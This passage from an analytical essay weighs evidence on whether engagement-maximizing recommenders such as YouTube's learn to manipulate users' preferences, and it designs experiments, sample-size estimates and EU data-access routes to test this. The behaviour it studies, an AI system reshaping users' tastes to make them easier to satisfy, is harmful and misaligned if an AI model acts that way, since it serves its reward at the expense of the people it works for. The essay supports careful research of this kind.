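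A defender who blames weak drift on a short horizon is therefore arguing for the 5%.

### The 2021 forum exchange

Zach Freitas-Groff (zdgroff) began a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2021 that covered many of these disagreements. reallyeli's simpler explanation, that people become more extreme as a by-product of what they click on, is the feedback hypothesis.

A commenter called nora defended Russell's argument, saying there is strong pressure towards manipulation if people's preferences are malleable enough for a system to make them more predictable and if recommenders are strong enough to detect this. nora thought both conditions were probably true. That is a reason to start with a fairly high belief that recommenders manipulate preferences, but the second condition is doubtful for a system that is never rewarded for what users do later.

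Ozzie Gooen pointed to anecdotes about news channels changing people. If those are right, Gooen argued, it is not much harder to believe that recommenders change people by leading them to such channels. zdgroff replied that news channels probably work through prolonged exposure, which a recommender could achieve only by getting someone to watch many videos. The reward from those clicks, zdgroff argued, should be far larger than the reward from any later change in the person. Gooen found prolonged exposure easy to believe, since people spend a lot of time on YouTube and it often recommends the same clusters of videos.

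zdgroff's reply works for videos that people already want to click on. Training would favour those anyway, so any change in the viewer is a by-product. It doesn't work for content that gets fewer clicks at first, such as item B in the earlier example or the opposing articles in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

reallyeli and SamClarke also clarified what "learned" should mean. reallyeli had asked whether the algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally", and SamClarke doubted that any deployed model could be said to have goals. SamClarke read Russell as claiming only that changing preferences is a good way to do well on the training objective. reallyeli agreed to drop "intentionally" and ask only why training had selected the model, which is what the selection claim is about.

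zdgroff suggested giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first group had become more predictable. Greater predictability would count against the little-effect hypothesis, but either feedback or learned manipulation could produce it. An experiment suggested by reallyeli could help distinguish those two. It would offer the algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and a less clickable one that polarizes those who do click. If the algorithm chose the polarizing item, feedback alone would be a poor explanation.

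zdgroff expected a null result, and thought it would be interesting only with access to one of the algorithms Russell was talking about and data on a similar scale. That is sensible, because an experiment with a much weaker recommender would probably find nothing whether or not YouTube manipulates people.

### Sceptics and theorists

Hosseinmardi and colleagues consider popular accounts of manipulation overstated and put more weight on what people already want. They cite research showing that after the right-wing social network Parler closed, overall consumption of conspiratorial content hardly changed, because users found it elsewhere on the web. If demand is that persistent, we should consider the little-effect hypothesis more likely before seeing an audit's results. The researchers still accept that such content may harm people and that platforms may be responsible for reducing the harm.

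Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distrusted armchair theories about technologies that affect billions of very different people, and would let even medium-quality data overrule them. The data Shah had seen did "not seem kind to the hypothesis", though Shah allowed that better data might exist. Overall, Shah thought nobody knew whether recommenders were a major problem. Specialists' worries didn't settle the question for Shah, who suspected that bad arguments had drawn many of them to the subject.

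Shah is right to prefer data to speculation here, but even a careful audit is much better evidence about exposure than about selection.

Some advocates of more work on recommenders have accepted part of this criticism. Vendrov and Nixon had argued that aligning recommenders with users' interests was an important cause. In October 2021, after a comment by Shah, they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument didn't depend strongly on those harms.

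Carroll and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They add that engagement figures can't be used to detect it, since a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged. Kasirzadeh and Evans urge caution about using reinforcement learning in media recommenders, but concede that their simulation shows little about how user tampering would look on a real platform.

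These are good reasons not to lower one's belief much after a null result. They aren't reasons to start with a high belief.

### When every null result has an excuse

The theory that engagement-maximizing recommenders manipulate user preferences predicts nothing if its defenders can explain away every null result. Krueger and colleagues give reasons why a learner might not pursue an incentive, and defenders can always add others, such as short horizons, slow effects or rare users.

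But if weak drift is just as likely with manipulation as without it, then so is strong drift, because the two probabilities have to add up to 1 in each case. A defender who dismisses weak drift for this reason can't cite another audit's strong drift as support, and has to find evidence other than the audits.

Each excuse also implies a prediction. Someone who blames a weak recommender or a short horizon should expect larger shifts from recommenders that are stronger or optimize over longer horizons, and someone who says only a few users are susceptible should expect large changes in those users. If researchers look properly and find none of this, anyone defending the manipulation claim should become less confident in it instead of switching to another excuse.

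The objection therefore works against anyone who makes excuses without accepting these consequences. It doesn't show that every version of the theory is untestable, because some versions have already done badly when tested.

### Which versions the audits weaken

Belief in the theory as a whole can fall only slightly, from 30% to 27%, while belief in one version of it falls sharply. Suppose the original 30% consists of 5% for a recommender that moves large numbers of people to the extremes and 25% for one that works slowly or on few people. If weak drift has a probability of 0.1 under the first version and 0.7 under the second, the theory gives it the same overall probability of 0.6. After an audit finds weak drift, belief in the first version falls from 5% to less than 1%, while belief in the second rises from 25% to 26%.

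Confidence in the claim that YouTube has been radicalizing large numbers of its users since 2019 should change in a similar way. In the replay experiment, recommendations were less partisan than what partisan viewers went on to choose, and participants in the 2020 panel rarely followed recommendations to more extreme kinds of channels. These results weaken the feedback version of the claim as well as the learned one.

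These audits are much less informative about the years before 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note YouTube's claim that its 2019 changes cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. If that is accurate, the earlier recommender may have behaved quite differently. The main evidence against mass radicalization before 2019 is that the far-right audience in the earlier panel didn't grow.

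The audits provide little evidence about slow shifts in taste. Suppose that over two years a recommender turns someone who likes both long documentaries and comedy clips into someone who wants only the clips. An audit that scores political slant will find no drift, and a replayed history will already contain the new taste, as Dana's did. Habits are even harder to audit, because the researchers decide how often a bot opens the app.

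HackerNoon's *Ensuring Ethical AI* describes an attempt to measure something closer to this on Amazon. The researchers analysed more than 50,000 users with a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences. Barrier-to-Exit rose significantly over time, but the way they calculated it biased the sample, so the result may not apply to Amazon's customers in general. An increase also wouldn't show that the recommender had learned to manipulate anyone, because giving more weight to old purchases could also make new tastes harder to establish.

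Large effects on a few people can disappear in an average. If a recommender moved 2% of its users by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations. The margin of error in the experiment that switched on X's algorithm was about four times as large.

Chandio and Nithyanand looked directly at people whose views had become more extreme and at the channels those people favoured. The language in these channels' videos contained 39.8% more anger than in videos from channels favoured by people whose views had stayed stable. Changes in what channels produced generally came before changes in what people watched, but for anger in the more extreme group the influence seemed to run in both directions. Creators may therefore have been responding to these viewers as well as influencing them.

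This is tentative because the study had usable histories from only 52 such people, and it didn't isolate the recommender's role. But if engagement from a small audience leads creators to make angrier videos, that audience's choices can change even if the ranking rule stays the same. A bot that watches for a few days could record the angrier videos, but not what led creators to make them or how they affected people who watched them for a year.

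## Designing a test that could decide the question

A direct test of the selection claim has to vary how far ahead a recommender counts reward and then measure what its users want. Only a platform could run the strongest version, because it involves retraining the recommender, but large platforms already have the tools from their ordinary product tests.

### One recommender, two horizons

The experiment would go like this:

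1. Train two copies of the recommender with the same network, inputs and candidate videos. One copy's reward covers only the response to the current video, and the other's covers the next two months.
2. Recruit volunteers who took no part in the training, and give them a choice test.
3. Assign each volunteer at random to one of the two copies for six months.
4. Repeat the choice test.
5. Move everyone to the same recommender, and test them again three months later to see whether any difference lasts.

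Each copy should learn from its own group of users. Companies usually pool their logs, but a short-horizon copy trained on people whose tastes the other copy had changed would no longer be a clean comparison. Engineers would also have to stop adjusting the copies in response to A/B tests, since those adjustments could indirectly optimize the short-horizon copy for longer-term results.

In the choice test, everyone picks what to watch from the same sets of videos, which neither copy has selected. People should have already sampled the videos, so that their choices reflect taste and not guesses about quality. Each set also needs a "none of these" option, because the test would otherwise miss someone who, like Ines the documentary enthusiast, has become harder to please.

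The theory predicts that preferences will shift more under the longer horizon, and towards whatever yields more engagement. To check the second prediction, researchers could use each person's answers to work out how often they would accept videos from their favourite category. In the earlier example with ten categories, the viewer with one strong interest would score 55% and the viewer with none would score 10%. If the long-horizon copy is making people easier to satisfy, this score should rise more in its group.

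The longer horizon has to exceed the time tastes take to change. In the example of items A and B, the more slowly the user warmed to B, the longer the horizon had to be before steering increased total engagement. An experiment that compared one hour with one day could therefore find no shift in preferences on a platform where a two-month horizon would produce a large one. Adding groups with horizons of a day and a week would show at what horizon any effect begins.

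A null result would count heavily against the theory if the long-horizon copy had clearly brought people back more often and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a tiny extra shift in tastes. The copy would then have earned later reward without changing people's tastes. If it hadn't brought people back more often, the null result would be harder to interpret, because the copy may have been too weak to exploit its longer horizon. A shift towards tastes that are harder to satisfy would support influence but count against direction.

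Even the predicted result would leave one explanation other than manipulation. A recommender with a longer horizon may recommend better videos, and people may come to like good videos more. Ruling this out requires a third group, whose recommender also plans two months ahead but gets no reward from changing users' tastes.

### Retraining with the link cut

Kasirzadeh and Evans's Definition 2 of user tampering compares a recommender's policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect later preferences. A company could switch off that effect in a simulation of users, though nobody can do so in real people.

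Carroll and colleagues describe how to build such a simulation from logs. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the record of what the user saw and chose. An assumed rule turns these preferences into a predicted choice from the next set of items, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people chose. To look further ahead, the company adds each simulated choice to the record and repeats the process.

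The company would then train its recommender twice, once with simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see and once with simulated users whose tastes don't. The second run must remove only the effect of recommendations on tastes. The recommender should still have to learn each user's tastes from their clicks, because showing someone a cooking video to find out whether they like cooking is part of its job. If it no longer had to learn them, its policy would change for reasons unrelated to tampering.

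Taken literally, the definition is too easy to meet, because the two policies need to differ in only one situation, and two training runs with different random starting points will differ in many. The company would therefore need several runs with the link intact and several with it cut. If two intact runs differ on 8% of recommendations, and an intact run and a cut run differ on 9%, the extra percentage point could easily be noise.

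The definition also covers drift that a myopic recommender causes by accident. To separate steering from this drift, the company could repeat the test with a short horizon. If cutting the link changes the long-horizon policy much more than the short-horizon one, planning ahead probably explains the difference. The company should then run both long-horizon policies, the original and the one trained with the link cut, on simulated users with the link intact. This would check whether the original policy shifts users' tastes further and gets more engagement by doing so.

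Boredom complicates the comparison. People tire of a comedian after twenty clips in a row, and a sensible recommender varies the feed to prevent this. If the simulation freezes boredom along with taste, the retrained recommender may show the same comedian all evening. The two policies would then differ greatly, even though the original recommender had not manipulated anyone. The test's designers have to decide in advance which changes in a user count as changes in preference.

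A poor simulation could also make a manipulative recommender look harmless. If the network has learned little about how tastes change, cutting the link changes almost nothing, and the two policies will match regardless of what the real recommender does. The network also has to predict how people would respond to sequences of recommendations that may never have appeared in the logs. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful that it can if the logs come from many different recommenders. A company could check the test's sensitivity by adding an obvious opportunity to steer users, such as a category they reliably come to love after ten showings, and seeing whether the test detects a recommender that exploits it.

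This test costs less than a six-month experiment and changes no one's tastes, so it makes sense to run it first. The recommender trained with the link cut can then serve the third group in the live experiment. If the ordinary long-horizon copy shifts tastes further than this one does, better recommendations are no longer a good explanation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans point out a practical difficulty with recommenders that rely on a model of a user's old tastes. If someone develops an interest in politics for reasons of their own, the system will keep offering them too little of it. The company could update the model using trends among people outside the experiment, which would capture a general surge of interest before an election but not one person's new hobby. The third group might therefore get worse recommendations, and some of its members might leave.

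### Changed compared with what?

The comparison between horizons doesn't require an estimate of how people would have changed without a recommender. Researchers would need that estimate to measure a recommender's total effect on tastes, and their result can depend on the baseline they choose.

Suppose 40% of the videos people choose in the first test are documentaries, and the figure is 30% after six months with the recommender. The other figures here are also invented:

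| Baseline | Documentaries chosen after six months | Apparent effect of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the start | 40% | −10 points |
| Random feed | 35% | −5 points |
| Chronological feed | 25% | +5 points |
| No feed | 42% | −12 points |

The choice among the four baselines slightly changes what the test measures. Using people's initial tastes, which Carroll and colleagues call a very crude option, attributes every change to the recommender, including changes caused by a new job or a new baby. A random feed shows people many items they would never choose, and many people would stop using it. A chronological feed may still include accounts that an earlier algorithm led people to follow. People with no feed will watch television or open another app, which may also change their tastes.

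Carroll and colleagues would ideally ask how preferences would evolve if the user were omniscient, and they use the random feed as a practical approximation. The approximation may not be close, because someone who knew about every video on YouTube would be unlikely to watch them at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard the difference between natural and induced change as an open problem.

A test should probably use at least two baselines and report the results for each. If the recommender reduces interest in documentaries compared with a random feed but increases it compared with a chronological one, its effect depends on which feed it is compared with.

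### How many people

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, *d*, measured in standard deviations of the choice-test score. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For two groups of equal size, this gives

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. The last column allows for 30% of participants dropping out:

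| Effect to detect | People per group at the end | People per group at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (the shift in attitudes on X) | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 9,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 56,100 |

Adding the third group means the experiment needs more participants. If the ordinary long-horizon recommender shifts tastes by 0.05 standard deviations and the one with the link cut shifts them by 0.03, the incentive accounts for only 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that difference would take about 168,000 people across the three groups. YouTube could run this as a small product test, but it would far exceed most university budgets.

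Adjusting for people's scores on the first choice test can reduce these numbers. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the random variation, and 3,200 people per group would be enough to detect a shift of 0.05.

Dropout can also bias the result. Suppose 70% of the short-horizon group finish the experiment, compared with 75% of the long-horizon group, because its feed keeps a few more comedy fans interested. If those extra finishers like comedy half a standard deviation more than everyone else, the long-horizon group will score 0.033 standard deviations higher (0.05 × 0.5 / 0.75) without anyone's tastes having changed. Adjusting for scores on the first test helps, but not if people leave because their tastes are changing. The researchers should pay everyone to take the final test, including those who have deleted the app.

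If, as in the earlier example, only 2% of people shift by a full standard deviation, detecting the average effect takes 39,200 people per group. Suppose a short questionnaire could pick out a tenth of users that included all the susceptible ones. The average effect within that tenth would be 0.2 standard deviations, and about 390 people per group would be enough, though researchers would have to screen about 3,900 to fill each group. Nobody has such a questionnaire yet. Researchers could look for signs of susceptibility in half of the data and test them on the other half. Searching through dozens of subgroups without this precaution would almost certainly produce a false positive.

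Even a very large experiment will underestimate the effect if creators respond to the long-horizon group by making more extreme videos, because the other groups will see those videos too. Assigning whole countries to different horizons would avoid this, but there are too few countries for a precise result.

### Changing tastes on purpose

An experiment that could confirm the theory might change thousands of people's tastes in ways they didn't ask for, and those changes may last after the experiment ends.

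Deliberately shaping preferences isn't always wrong. Kanwal and Tran (2026) note in *Constructive Alignment* that schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less. Kanwal and Tran would judge an AI system's influence partly by whether people endorse the result on reflection. Researchers could show participants the results of their first and last choice tests and ask whether they welcome the difference. But people whose tastes have changed will judge the change by their new tastes, so researchers should also ask participants at the start which changes they would welcome.

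Participants should know that the experiment may alter what they enjoy, but not which group they are in. Some will then monitor their own habits more closely than ordinary users do, which could make the effect look smaller. The experiment should exclude children, and the pool of candidate videos should exclude material about gambling or extreme dieting. Excluding that material protects participants but removes some of the topics where steering might be most profitable, so a null result would be weaker evidence about the full platform.

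The experiment would be easier to justify ethically on a platform that already uses a long horizon, because it would move some people to a shorter one and nobody would face more pressure than they do now.

The choice test itself may change participants' preferences. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that choosing something can make people like it more, especially if their initial preferences were weak. If the researchers gave the first test to only half of the participants, they could see whether taking it affected the results of the second test.

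People's immediate wants can also differ from their longer-term aims. Someone may want a comedy clip tonight and still want to be a person who watches documentaries. The test could ask people to choose one video for now and another for next week because, as Kanwal and Tran note, people often favour immediate rewards more strongly when the moment arrives. A feed that changed only the choice for now might have strengthened an impulse without altering the person's longer-term aims.

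### What outsiders can do

Researchers can't change the horizon without a platform's help, but they can improve on existing audits, for example by building sock puppets whose tastes change in response to what they are shown.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) is a step towards such a test. Its software uses reinforcement learning to find which actions, such as liking or skipping, push a TikTok feed towards a chosen topic and mood. In one experiment, it got TikTok to show twice as much negative mental-health content as in a controlled comparison. The software adapts its behaviour but not its goal, so it acts like a persistent user with fixed tastes.

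A responsive puppet would instead start with, say, a 30% chance of watching a fitness video in full, and this chance would rise slightly with each one it saw. Kaplan and colleagues ran their TikTok accounts in phases of 200 videos and copied them between the first two phases. Researchers could similarly make three copies of an account for comparison, two with fixed tastes and one with responsive tastes. The difference between the two fixed copies would show how much feeds vary by chance, and any further difference in the third would show how strongly the recommender amplifies a growing taste.

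An audit could use responsive puppets, which are automated accounts whose simulated tastes change with what they are shown. It would measure the feedback loop between recommendations and tastes under an assumed rule for how tastes change. That rule has to come from experiments on people, and if it is wrong, the result will be wrong too. Like ordinary puppets, responsive ones could reveal a policy of steering users' tastes only if the recommender had already learned it from real users.

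Mosnar and colleagues' data requests to TikTok returned almost complete viewing histories, so volunteers could donate their histories every few months and take a choice test each time. Researchers could also replay a volunteer's history up to January into a clone that keeps the volunteer's January tastes. If the volunteer's feed later diverged from the clone's, one likely reason would be that the volunteer's behaviour had changed. The choice tests would help show whether a change in taste explained the new behaviour, but not what had caused the change in taste.

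The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). To get a causal answer, researchers could pay volunteers in the EU to use either that recommender or the personalized one, assigned at random, for six months, and give both groups the choice test. This would measure how personalization influences tastes, but it wouldn't show whether the personalized recommender had selected for that influence.

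In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. Under these guidelines, platforms should present the profiling and non-profiling options equally and stop collecting data to profile anyone who chooses the non-profiling option. This would make the comparison cleaner, but if platforms comply, volunteers who switch back will get recommendations based on an old profile. Their engagement at that point would be a poor guide to their tastes, which is another reason to rely on the choice test.

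### Data under Article 40

The DSA also gives researchers a way to get data from the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on a platform, and Article 40(4) covers data that isn't. To get non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, and be studying systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. The national regulator where the platform is established, usually Ireland's, normally decides within 80 working days whether to request the data for them.

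In principle, researchers can use the EU's data-access procedure to request much of the data needed to test the theory. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025), which sets out the procedure, lists examples of data they can request, including individual histories of exposure and engagement, data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. A platform can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds, though the regulator may require researchers to work in a secure environment. The platform can still object that the data doesn't exist.

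The route had given no researchers access to data by mid-September 2026. Researchers had submitted 49 applications by 19 May (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), and a Commission official said that none had yet led to access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Four months later regulators still hadn't approved any, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (reported in Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

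Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the rejections in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened in October 2025 and heard in February 2026 that the application had failed five of seven conditions. Among other problems, it hadn't sufficiently justified the data and time periods requested, and the documents meant to prove the researchers' status weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

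Article 40 gives access to data but doesn't include the power to order an experiment. The most useful request would be for the results of past A/B tests that compared short and long horizons, with both groups' viewing records for several months after each test. Researchers could then check whether, during periods when both groups had the same recommender, people from the long-horizon group accepted different kinds of videos when offered them. This is weaker than a choice test because the recommender would still have learned different things about the two groups.

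Such a request would also have to concern a systemic risk. A shift towards extreme fasting videos might qualify as a risk to physical and mental well-being, but a shift from documentaries to comedy probably wouldn't, even though it could be equally good evidence for the theory.

Researchers might have a better chance with a smaller request, asking only when the company launched each version of its recommender and how far into the future that version counted reward. This information would include no personal data and would plausibly count as data related to content recommendations. It couldn't show whether anyone's tastes had changed, but it would show which past audits had examined a recommender whose training could reward changing them.
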